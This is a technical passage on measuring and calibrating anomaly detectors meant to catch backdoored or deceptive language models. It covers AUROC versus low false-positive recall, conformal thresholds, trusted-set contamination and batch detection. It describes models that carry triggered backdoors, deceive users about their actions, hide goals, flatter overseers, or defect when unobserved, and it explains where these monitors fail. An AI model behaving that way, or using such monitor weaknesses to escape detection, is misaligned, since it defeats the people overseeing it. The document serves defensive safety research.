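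Balanced test sets are common, and both the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test and *ConfGuard* used one. They are a sensible way to measure recall and the false-positive rate, since a test set with the true share of anomalies might contain hardly any. But it is a mistake to read accuracy or precision on a balanced set as a forecast for deployment. Readers can put their own estimate of $\pi$ into the formula if a paper reports both recall and the false-positive rate, but not if it reports only AUROC.

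The same effect appears in F1, which combines precision and recall as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a benchmark that tested whether methods could detect a concept in a language model's activations. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, F1 dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis. The methods may have been just as good at telling positive examples from negative ones at both shares. A detector with a constant recall of 56% and a constant false-positive rate of 3% would show almost exactly the drop seen for sparse autoencoders, and one with 73% and 37% would show the drop seen for principal component analysis.

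When anomalies are this rare, reducing false alarms matters far more than raising recall. Replacing the bell-curve detector with the partial one at the same 1% false-positive rate would catch nine anomalies instead of five, but there would still be 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine at 50% recall, the detector could flag only five of the 999,990 normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 0.0005%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is that low, an evaluator would need to test it on about 600,000 normal inputs without a false alarm. With the 313 clean prompts in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test, an evaluator can at best show that the rate is below about 1%.

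### The argument from membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that research on machine-learning privacy should favour low false-positive rates, as computer security had long done. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Like an anomaly detector, it gives each example a score and compares it with a threshold.

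Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

Carlini and colleagues give a real example of an attack that guesses that a data point was in the training data if the model has a low loss on it. On an image classifier, this attack was 60% accurate on a balanced set. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At every false-positive rate below 20%, it did no better than chance, and at 0.1% its recall was zero. The attack was better at identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% of images with the highest loss. This raises its AUROC, which averages recall over all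 false-positive rates, including those above 50% that no attacker would accept. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible, and reporting recall at a false-positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

This became the convention in the field. *LeakBoost* (2026), a membership-inference paper, uses recall and partial AUROC at low false-positive rates as its main measures and reports the full AUROC only as a supplement.

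Only part of the argument applies to anomaly detection. False alarms are a serious problem for both privacy attacks and anomaly detection, so performance at high false-positive rates is often irrelevant. But a privacy attacker can succeed by identifying only a few members, whereas a single missed anomaly may do great harm when the detector is meant to guard against a treacherous turn. A detector that identifies 0.1% of anomalies with certainty and guesses on the rest would be excellent for a privacy attack but nearly useless as a safeguard. Many uses of an anomaly detector therefore require high recall at a low false-positive rate.

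### What AUROC is good for

The main advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't require a threshold. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) notes that AUROC evaluates a detector separately from the method for setting its threshold, but that anyone who uses the detector will need a threshold. The separation helps a researcher compare two ways of scoring activations, because the tolerable false-positive rate depends on an application that may not exist yet, and a poor threshold rule could make a good scoring method look bad.

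AUROC is also much more stable on small test sets because it uses every pair of normal and anomalous inputs. With 313 normal inputs, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the three or so that score highest. Across repeated tests on fresh samples of 313 normal inputs and 313 anomalies, the bell-curve detector's AUROC would typically vary by about 0.01 around 0.95, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would vary by about nine percentage points around 50%. A ten-point difference in recall between two detectors could easily be due to chance.

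Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, estimated how much performance a user would lose by choosing a detector on one measure while caring about another. They ran four standard detectors with various settings on up to 172 datasets made from ordinary classification problems. A user who needed high recall at a 1% false-positive rate lost, on average, 2.4% of the best achievable recall by choosing on AUROC, and 0.9% by choosing on partial AUROC up to a 5% false-positive rate. When anomalies made up 5% of the training data, the losses were 5.2% and 1.1%.

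Škvára and colleagues conclude that AUROC is a poor guide for practitioners. They report that analysts in computer security can investigate only a fixed number of alerts a day, and that antivirus makers tolerate false-positive rates of around 0.01% or less. But their results are less damaging to AUROC than their conclusion suggests. Choosing a detector by AUROC led to small losses on average, and AUROC put the four detectors in the same overall order as most of the other measures did. For users who needed high recall at a 1% false-positive rate, choosing by recall at 5% was worse than choosing by AUROC, with an average loss of 4.5%. Recall at one false-positive rate can be a misleading guide to recall at nearby rates, especially when the estimate is noisy. This favours partial AUROC for selecting methods, although these were simple tabular datasets and none of the anomalies came from inside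 a neural network.

### Recent papers that report both

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report both AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and the two sometimes lead to different conclusions. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent misleads its user about its actions. One result had an AUROC of 0.979, but recall was only 56.8% at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Some honest transcripts must therefore have scored higher than most deceptive ones, a problem that is more extreme with the swamped detector. If honest and deceptive scores had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have given a recall of about 71% at 1%. These probes learned from labelled examples of deception, which an anomaly detector doesn't have, but the metrics work the same way.

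Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also trained probes on labelled falsehoods and used them to catch agents secretly pursuing a side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's visible actions. The probe therefore ranked 1.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 2.3% for the monitor, and the difference between the detectors was clearer at a 1% false-positive rate. In another test, two models both denied having a hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data similar to its training data, it had 94% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. These last two figures are more useful than the AUROC to someone planning to deploy the probe, because they also depend on how well the threshold transfers.

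*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) re-tested BEAT, a backdoor detector. BEAT's original paper had reported an average AUROC of 0.996 and 100% recall at a 5% false-positive rate on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. On six models with backdoors that change the answer to a classification task, BEAT's recall at the same false-positive rate was between 0 and 2%. Random scores would have given 5% recall, so clean inputs were more likely than triggered ones to get the highest scores.

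Zhong and Raghunathan report detection rates directly. Their method looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most. Across nine backdoor set-ups, it flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered completions, with a false-positive rate below 1.04%. That range is more informative to a prospective user than an average AUROC would be. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million inputs, even if it caught every triggered completion.

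### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for backdoors in image classifiers, needs a measure that also covers defences that produce no anomaly score. Many of them try to repair the model, for example by removing the neurons that carry the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (2024) therefore evaluates what happens to the classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that it labels correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) combines the drops in both:

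$$\text{DER}=\frac12+\frac{\delta_A-\delta_C}{2}$$

Here $\delta_A$ is how much the defence lowers the attack success rate, and $\delta_C$ is how much it lowers clean accuracy. Each is zero if the corresponding rate rises.

If a defence cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, its DER is $0.5+(0.95-0.02)/2=0.965$. The scale starts at 0, but the baseline is 0.5, the score of a defence that does nothing.

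To apply DER to detectors, Keenan and colleagues count every rejected image as mishandled. Rejecting a triggered image lowers attack success, and rejecting a clean one that the classifier would have labelled correctly lowers clean accuracy. If the classifier is almost always right on clean images and the backdoor almost always works, the rating is approximately

$$\text{DER}\approx\frac{1+R-F}{2}$$

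DER is the detector's accuracy on a balanced test set. One percentage point of false positives cancels out one point of recall, however rare the anomalies are. At their best thresholds, the bell-curve detector would score about 0.88, the partial detector 0.95 and the swamped detector 0.975. The swamped detector therefore gets the highest score, even though it catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. The bell-curve detector would reach its best score by rejecting 12% of clean inputs.

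### Choosing thresholds and layers with the test labels

Finding those best thresholds requires knowing which test inputs are anomalies. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised DER on the test images, both for their own method and for two rival detectors. This is fair among the detectors, but the scores for the five repair methods came from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard and used default settings, so the detectors had an advantage. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, which judges whole models rather than inputs, likewise sets each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the models under test. Its appendix adds a check in which the threshold is set using only benign models.

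Part of the advantage is that the chosen threshold can fit chance patterns in the test set. With 50 normal inputs and 50 anomalies, a detector that assigned scores at random would average about 56% accuracy at its best threshold. This effect almost disappears with the thousands of images that Keenan and colleagues used, but the advantage of knowing where the anomalies' scores lie remains. A defender who has only trusted inputs can choose a false-positive rate but cannot measure the resulting recall, and so cannot find the best balance between the two. For deployment, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted set, which works only if that set is large and representative enough.

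*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how to avoid the problem in a small test with 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs. To measure accuracy, it sets the threshold using only 50 of the clean inputs, scores the detector on the other 50 and 50 attacked inputs, and averages the results over 30 random splits. It computes AUROC and recall at a 5% false-positive rate on all 200 inputs. That recall still depends on the five highest-scoring clean inputs, so it is less precise than it looks.

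AUROC removes the choice of threshold, but researchers can still use the test labels to make other choices, such as which layer to monitor. A detector may work well on some of a language model's dozens of layers and badly on others. Johnston and colleagues report separate results for the average over single layers, for all layers combined and for a "best" layer. Llama had failed to learn the quirk on the hemisphere task, so there should have been little to detect, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC with all layers combined was 0.517. At layer 10 alone, it was 0.616, higher than the combined score of any online detector on that task. The paper defines the best score as the highest from any layer or from the combination, but the same layer recurs across tasks for a given detector, and its score is sometimes below the combined one. Johnston and colleagues may therefore have picked one layer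 for its overall performance across tasks. That would inflate the scores less than choosing a layer for each task, but it would still use labels that a defender lacks.

Such choices can fail badly on a different kind of anomaly. Škvára and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, to one class of heart-monitoring records. One setting gave an AUROC of 0.87 on anomalies from class 5 and 0.02 on anomalies from class 8, while another gave 0.74 and 0.99. Someone with only the class 5 anomalies would have chosen the first setting, and the detector would have ranked nearly every class 8 anomaly below the normal records. For backdoors, a fairer procedure is to choose layers and settings on some planted anomalies and report the score on backdoors of a different type. Even then, a choice that works across several backdoors may not work on natural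 misbehaviour.

### Blocking, review and filtering

The right measure depends on what happens after an alarm. If a missed anomaly costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, the expected cost per input is

$$\pi(1-R)\,c_m+(1-\pi)F\,c_f$$

DER's equal weighting of recall and false positives is appropriate when $\pi c_m=(1-\pi)c_f$. For this to hold with ten anomalies in a million inputs, a missed anomaly must be about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer one minute, a miss must be as bad as losing about 1,700 hours of work. That is plausible for a model that may sabotage its operators, but not for one that may print an insult.

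If the system blocks flagged inputs automatically, every false alarm denies someone a legitimate answer, so the relevant measure is recall at a very low false-positive rate. It also matters whether that rate is measured per step or per run. Hollinsworth and colleagues score each step of an agent's run. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, a system that stopped the agent at the first alarm would interrupt about 15% of honest 16-step runs, assuming the alarms were independent.

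When people review the alarms, the number they can examine limits the false-positive rate. If reviewers can read 100 of the million inputs, the rate has to be about 0.01%. The partial detector would then flag nine of the ten anomalies, the bell-curve detector would on average flag fewer than one, and the swamped detector would flag none. Precision among the highest-scoring inputs measures this directly, but only if the test set has a realistic share of anomalies.

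Keenan and colleagues propose saving time by having a fast monitor with a low threshold pass suspicious inputs to a slower one. Their own method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, while detectors that read activations take about 0.1 seconds. If one of these detectors screened every prompt and passed on 5% of them, the average would be about 0.7 seconds. The fast monitor needs high recall above all, because any anomaly it misses never reaches the slower one. A Mahalanobis detector would be a poor choice for the software-engineer backdoor, where its AUROC is 0.554, so it would miss most of the triggered prompts at any threshold that saved much time.

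When a detector is used to filter training data, missed examples matter more than false alarms. A false alarm removes one clean training example, which is rarely important, whereas a few missed poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers in this area therefore often fix recall and report the false-positive rate. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), on models that learn from pairs of images and captions, gives the false-positive rate at 100% recall. It also measures the effect of filtering on the resulting model by checking its clean accuracy and whether the attack still works. The false-positive rate at 100% recall depends entirely on the lowest-scoring poisoned example, so it can be as unstable as recall at a tiny false-positive rate.

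*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) instead reports the false-positive rate at 95% recall. With one type of image encoder, detectors based on local outliers had false-positive rates above 1% for only two of the attacks. Some of the false positives were also noisy image–caption pairs that did not improve the model, so removing them did even less harm than the rate implies.

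## The trusted set: size, coverage and purity

A detector's builders use trusted inputs to fit the detector and to calibrate it. Fitting means estimating what normal processing looks like, for example by computing the mean and covariance of the activations. Calibration means using the scores of normal inputs to choose the alarm threshold. Fitting takes more inputs when the network has more activations, while calibration takes more when false alarms have to be rarer, regardless of the network's size.

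### Fitting 4,096 dimensions with 1,000 inputs

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A thousand trusted inputs can't determine it, because 1,000 points span at most 999 dimensions, just as two points span a line and three span a plane. The estimated variance in the other 3,097 directions is zero. The Mahalanobis distance is then undefined, because it divides by the variance in each direction.

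Suppose a detector uses two activations and has only two trusted prompts, at (4, 4) and (6, 6), so the mean is (5, 5). The estimated variance is 4 in the direction where both activations rise together and zero in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A new prompt at (7, 7) has a Mahalanobis distance from the mean of $\sqrt{8/4}$, about 1.4. For a prompt at (7, 3), the distance is undefined because the formula divides 8 by zero.

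One remedy is projection, which drops the directions with no variance. Johnston and colleagues had too little data for one of their detectors, so they projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted inputs varied. *ReMaD* (2026), a method for classifying inputs and spotting unfamiliar ones, computes distance using a reduced set of directions, partly to discard noisy features. But an anomaly may show up only in a dropped direction. After projection, the prompt at (7, 3) is at distance zero, the same as a perfectly average prompt.

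Shrinkage instead gives every direction some variance, by mixing the estimated matrix with a simple one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{p}\,I$$

Here $p$ is the number of activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)/p$ is the average variance. With $\lambda=0.1$, the variances in the example become 3.8 and 0.2. The prompt at (7, 7) is still about 1.4 from the centre, and the one at (7, 3) is 6.3 away. With $\lambda=0.05$ and the same data, the prompt at (7, 3) would be 8.9 away, so the difference comes entirely from $\lambda$. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about Bayesian versions of the detector, whose covariance estimates depend strongly on the prior assumptions when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.

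Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens the detection of chatbot requests outside the tasks the chatbot was trained on. They used a language model with 768 activations per request and fine-tuned it on five examples of each task. The AUROC was 0.850 when they computed the covariance from 60 examples and 0.989 when they computed it from about 30,000. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, which are still too few to determine a 768-dimensional matrix. A detector can evidently rank inputs well without a complete covariance matrix, presumably because most of the useful variation lies in relatively few directions.

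Shrinkage recovered much of the loss. With five examples per task, it raised the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944. When Talur and colleagues merged the tasks into three broad ones, leaving only 15 examples, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. Setting every covariance to zero and keeping only the variances did about as well in both cases. On another dataset, which had 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no difference. These tests involved unfamiliar requests rather than abnormal processing, but the estimation problem is the same.

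Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 activations per layer. Keenan and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector almost twice as many clean prompts (4,409) and still applied shrinkage, with $\lambda=0.05$. A shortage of trusted prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the detector performed near chance on the software-engineer backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues' own method doesn't estimate a covariance matrix over activations, so it can work with a smaller reference set. They varied this set from 50 to 2,500 images on a classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the picture. Performance improved little beyond 250 images. Even with 50 images, five for each of the ten classes, the version that compares a new image with each class separately and keeps the best match had an AUROC of 0.988. This result covers one attack on one classifier. The method also needs clean data to guide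 its changes to the weights, which in the image experiments was a separate set of 2,500 pictures.

### Calibrating a 1% threshold

The 50 images would be no use for setting a 1% threshold, which AUROC doesn't test because it measures only how well the detector ranks inputs. Setting a threshold also requires inputs that weren't used to fit the detector. If the detector fits its mean and covariance to 1,000 inputs in 4,096 dimensions and then uses projection, all 1,000 will normally be exactly the same distance from the mean (about 31.6), however odd some of them are. A threshold based on those distances would be meaningless.

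Suppose that 200 fresh trusted inputs are available. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds with a guaranteed average error rate, has a simple rule for this. For a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ inputs, compute

$$l=\lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha\rfloor$$

and put the threshold at the $l$-th highest score. Here $l=\lfloor 2.01\rfloor=2$, so the detector raises an alarm on anything that scores above the second-highest trusted input.

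The true false-positive rate $F$ depends on which 200 inputs happened to be in the sample. It is above some value $x$ only if at most one of the 200 scores lies in the top fraction $x$ of all normal scores. The probability of this is

$$P(F>x)=(1-x)^{200}+200\,x\,(1-x)^{199}$$

At $x=2.75\%$, the two terms are 0.004 and 0.021, which sum to 0.025, so there is a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above 2.75%. At $x=0.12\%$, they are 0.787 and 0.189, which sum to 0.976, so there is about a 2.5% chance that the true rate is below 0.12%. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs therefore has a 95% chance of flagging between about 0.1% and 2.8% of them.

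If no scores are tied, the true rate follows a Beta distribution for any $n$, $F\sim\text{Beta}(l,\,n+1-l)$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this result to Vladimir Vovk. With 10,000 inputs, $l=100$, which gives Beta(100, 9901). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points and the 95% range is roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

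| Trusted inputs used for calibration | Score used as the threshold | 95% range of the true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 313 | 3rd highest | 0.20% to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.48% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.81% to 1.2% |

The conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but a deployed detector normally has one threshold, computed from one set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how often a single set gives a much worse error rate than intended.

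The relative error depends mainly on $l$, the rank of the score used as the threshold. To get within about 20% of the target, $l$ has to be around 100, which takes 10,000 inputs for a 1% target and a million for a 0.01% target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* advises that about 1,000 inputs are enough for most purposes, based on an example with a 10% error rate, where $l$ is also 100.

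Keenan and colleagues suggest a 5% threshold. With the 313 trusted prompts from their "|DEPLOYMENT|" test, the true rate would probably be between 2.7% and 7.4%, which may be good enough for a first-stage monitor that uses little compute. But the rule can't set a threshold for the 0.0005% rate in the ten-in-a-million example with fewer than 199,999 trusted inputs, and with exactly that many, the true rate could still be 3.7 times the target.

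### Easy trusted questions, hard test questions

These calculations assume that future normal inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. That was true in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test, where both were ordinary chat prompts from one source. Jenner and colleagues say anomaly detection can be harder when normal untrusted inputs differ from trusted ones, and the 2025 quirky-model study deliberately included such a difference.

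Johnston and colleagues drew their trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and their test questions from the hardest quarter. The trusted questions also came from the data used to fine-tune the model, while the test questions were new to it, and the two sets of prompts used different names. A detector that responds to any of these differences will give a normal test prompt a high anomaly score even though the model is answering normally.

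AUROC can hide this problem because it compares the scores of normal and anomalous test inputs with each other, not with the scores of the trusted set. If hard questions raise all of the bell-curve detector's scores by two standard deviations, on both normal and anomalous prompts, its AUROC stays at 0.95. But a threshold that flags 1% of the easy normal questions will flag 37% of the hard ones. Adding more easy questions to the trusted set wouldn't fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong threshold.

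On two tasks, the correct answers also changed. For SciQ, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population task, which asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people, went from entirely "true" to entirely "false". Johnston and colleagues say they did not intend such an extreme shift, but kept both tasks to see how well the detectors would perform.

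As well as adding noise, this kind of shift can reverse a detector's ranking of normal and anomalous prompts. Consider a town of 20,000 people in India. When the prompt names an Alice-like character, the model should give the correct answer, "false". Every trusted prompt led to the answer "true", so activations that carry the answer "false" are far from the trusted ones, and this normal prompt gets a high anomaly score. When the prompt names a Bob-like character, the model should follow the faulty rule and say "true", because India is one of the ten most populous countries. This anomalous prompt then looks more like the trusted prompts than the normal one does. A detector that responds mostly to the answer would therefore score below 0.5.

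The SciQ results fit this explanation. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector on activations had an AUROC of 0.464 averaged over layers and 0.384 at layer 25. Detectors usually do well when the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts are far apart in the model's activations, but on SciQ they did badly even though the two groups were well separated. Johnston and colleagues think the shift in answers may be part of the reason. A large gap between the groups doesn't help if the normal group is just as far from the trusted set.

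But the population task had the same reversal, and one detector still scored 0.987 on it with Mistral, so the change of answer can't have dominated every detector's scores. The quirk probably left much stronger traces in Mistral on that task than on SciQ. Most detectors also scored below 0.5 on SciQ with Llama, but Llama never learned that quirk, so there was no faulty rule to detect.

Keenan and colleagues avoided these shifts when they tested their method on a quirky arithmetic model, using trusted questions from Alice and test questions of the same difficulty. Their offline detector scored a perfect 1.000. Because the difficulty was matched, this result does not show that the method tolerates harder questions. It also does not show that the method detects the faulty arithmetic itself, because the task had only two characters and the name alone could have separated the groups.

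Another of their experiments shows that a mismatch can matter a lot even when the task stays the same. They added random noise to all the trusted images, as if a poor camera had taken them, and left the test images alone. With the strongest noise, the AUROC of the version that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while the version that averages over all trusted images stayed at 0.985. The class-by-class version had scored higher on clean trusted data, so the more fragile version would have looked better in a test without a mismatch.

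A trusted set can also cover some normal inputs much better than others. If 2% of normal prompts are in a language the trusted set barely includes, a detector could flag half of those prompts and no other normal prompts, and its overall false-positive rate would be 1%. Conformal methods allow a separate threshold for each group, which fixes this for groups people have thought of. But each group then needs at least 99 trusted inputs for a 1% threshold, and thousands for a precise one.

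Keenan and colleagues mention that the threshold could instead follow the running statistics of the scores that arrive in use. It would then adapt to harder questions or a new language, but also to misbehaviour if enough of it arrived.

### Triggered inputs among the trusted ones

So far every trusted input has been normal. Using the classifier with the blended trigger, Keenan and colleagues replaced part of the trusted set with images containing either the same trigger as the test anomalies or a different one. The table gives the AUROC for the version of their method that averages over all trusted images and for the class-by-class version.

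| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all images | Class by class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

When the weights change slightly, the losses on images with the same trigger change together. If the trusted set contains a few of these images, a test image with that trigger looks more normal. Images with a different trigger rely on a different mechanism and barely weaken detection.

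Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful and conclude that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity. That is generous, because at 5% impurity the class-by-class version ranks 12.2% of pairs wrongly, up from 0.3%. This version may degrade more because the backdoor sends every triggered image to one class. If the classifier's predictions determine the groups, 125 triggered images in a trusted set of 2,500 would make up about a third of that class.

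These figures cover only the damage to the ranking. Contamination also affects calibration, and the effect can be severe even for a good detector. Suppose a detector ranks every triggered input above every normal one, so its AUROC is 1, and 50 of the 1,000 inputs used for calibration contain the trigger. Those 50 have the highest scores, so a 1% target puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, well inside the triggered group. The detector will raise no false alarms, but it will miss about 80% of the anomalies.

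Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version of this. With $n_0$ normal inputs and $n_1$ outliers in the calibration set, the average false-positive rate satisfies

$$F\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-G)$$

where $G$ is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. When outliers tend to score high, $G$ is well below $1-\alpha$ and the false-positive rate drops below its target. In the example, $G$ is 0.82 and the limit is about 0.1%. If the outliers instead score lower than the normal inputs, the guarantee fails and there may be too many false alarms.

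They also measured the effect on six image datasets, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. When 5% of the calibration images were outliers, the actual rate was 0.4%, and the same detector would have caught 1.96 times as many outliers with a clean calibration set. When 1% were outliers, the rate was 0.8%, and the detector would have caught 1.17 times as many with a clean set. Because more contamination led to fewer false alarms, someone who tracked only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

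Removing the highest-scoring inputs from the calibration set removes unusual normal inputs along with the outliers, and at 5% contamination it raised the false-positive rate to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues instead had people label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removed only the real outliers. This kept the false-positive rate at 0.8% and caught 1.79 times as many outliers as calibrating on the contaminated set did. Using the same 50 labels to build a small random clean set caught no outliers, because a 1% threshold needs at least 99 inputs.

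Their solution depends on people being able to recognise an outlier by looking at it. This is easy when the normal images show animals and vehicles and the outliers are house numbers, but much harder when an anomaly is an ordinary-looking answer that the model reached in an abnormal way.

### What checking outputs can establish

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which prompts contain the trigger, so they can reasonably assume that the model handles the trusted inputs normally. Other people usually have to judge this from the outputs. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that outputs are not enough for their method, whose users must trust "not just the outputs but the underlying mechanisms", and that a trusted set that meets this requirement may be hard to get.

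The quirky models show how an output check can fail. The answer about Tokyo is right even when the model follows the faulty rule, so a reviewer would accept it as trusted. If half of the prompts had Bob-like names and the faulty rule gave the right answer half of the time, accepting every correct answer would produce a trusted set in which a third of the inputs were anomalies. These anomalies would be the most damaging kind, because they rely on the same mechanism that the detector is supposed to catch. Johnston and colleagues could prevent this by using only Alice-like names in the trusted set because they had designed the quirk.

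If a backdoor were unreliable, some triggered prompts would enter the trusted set in the same way. A reviewer who judged only the responses would accept most of the prompts on which the backdoor failed to fire, even if the trigger had partly changed the model's processing.

With natural misbehaviour, the errors in the trusted set are likely to be the ones its reviewers tend to make. Johnston and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model learns to flatter its supervisors without their noticing. If the same supervisors choose the trusted answers, they will probably include flattering ones, and a detector fitted to those answers will treat flattery as normal.

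A model that behaves well for bad reasons, like the one in ARC's paperclip example, is an even harder case because every output can be correct. Jenner and colleagues note that the trusted data for such a model is just normal training data. Removing individual inputs would not help, since the motive influences how the model processes all of them. The detector learns the motive as part of normal processing, so it can't flag it. It can flag only a change in processing when the model starts to act against its operators.

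The change in a model's computation when it misbehaves could be small. A model that checks on every input whether it could get away with defecting, and normally concludes that it couldn't, already does most of the relevant computation on the trusted set. A backdoored model may likewise look for its trigger in every clean prompt. In both cases the check is part of normal processing, so the detector has to pick up the result of the check and what follows from it.

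## Judging inputs one at a time or together

A detector may miss a small change in processing on a single input but find it when many inputs show the same change. In *online detection*, the detector scores each input as it arrives, using only the trusted set. In *offline detection*, it scores a batch of unlabelled inputs together, so each score also depends on the rest of the batch. EleutherAI gave its offline detectors the trusted and test prompts, labelled by set, but did not label which test prompts were anomalous.

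"Offline" therefore describes what data the detector has, not just when it scores an input. A company that stores a day's prompts and scores each one overnight against the trusted set alone is still doing online detection. Conversely, a system could learn from last month's unlabelled prompts and then score a new prompt within milliseconds. The earlier prompts would help only if some of them were anomalies like the new one.

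Johnston and colleagues say online detection suits high-stakes problems, where the aim is to catch anomalous behaviour the first time it occurs in deployment. If a model's first act of sabotage could be catastrophic, operators can't wait to compare it with later ones. They say offline detection suits cases where operators can tolerate some failures, collect examples and gradually make the behaviour rarer. Offline detection also suits cleaning a training set, because all the examples are available before training starts.

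Once people have confirmed some failures, they can go beyond offline detection by using those failures as labelled examples. Keenan and colleagues suggest treating an input as more suspicious if the model's loss on it rises and falls with the model's loss on known anomalies.

### A shift that only the batch reveals

Suppose a detector uses 100 activations, rescaled so that on trusted inputs each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The anomalies have the same spread but are shifted by five standard deviations along one direction, a particular combination of activations. The detector doesn't know which direction.

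The Mahalanobis distance gives all 100 directions equal weight. A normal input has a squared distance of about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, and the shift adds 25. If the activations follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.87. With 4,096 activations, as in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the shift is much smaller relative to the ordinary variation in the squared distance, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58. A detector that used only the direction of the shift would have an AUROC above 0.999.

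A batch can reveal the direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch consists of anomalies shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations, the variance along that direction is

$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

When anomalies make up half of the batch, they add $0.25\times25=6.25$ to the variance, and the resulting variance of 7.25 is easy to spot among directions with a variance of about 1. When they make up one in a thousand inputs, they add only 0.025. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, the measured variance along any direction typically differs from its true value by about $\sqrt{2/1000}\approx0.045$. The anomaly's contribution is smaller than this noise, so it would be hard to see even if the direction were known in advance.

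Having to search for the direction makes the problem harder. With 1,000 normal inputs and 100 activations, the direction with the most measured variance will typically have a variance of about 1.7 by chance. A standard result about random matrices implies that this top direction starts to point towards the anomalies only when they add more than about $\sqrt{100/1000}\approx0.32$ to the variance along their own direction, which takes about 13 anomalies in the batch of 1,000.

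A larger batch has less noise, but the rarer the anomalies are, the more of them it must contain. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, the batch would need about 160,000 inputs, including 160 anomalies. If one in 100,000 is anomalous, it would need about 1.6 billion, including 16,000 anomalies.

### The quantum-entropy score

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) applied this idea to finding poisoned examples in training data. A standard technique for finding the directions of greatest variation can separate clean from poisoned examples if the two groups' averages are far apart relative to the spread within each group. But if the clean examples vary even more along an unrelated direction, the technique finds that direction instead.

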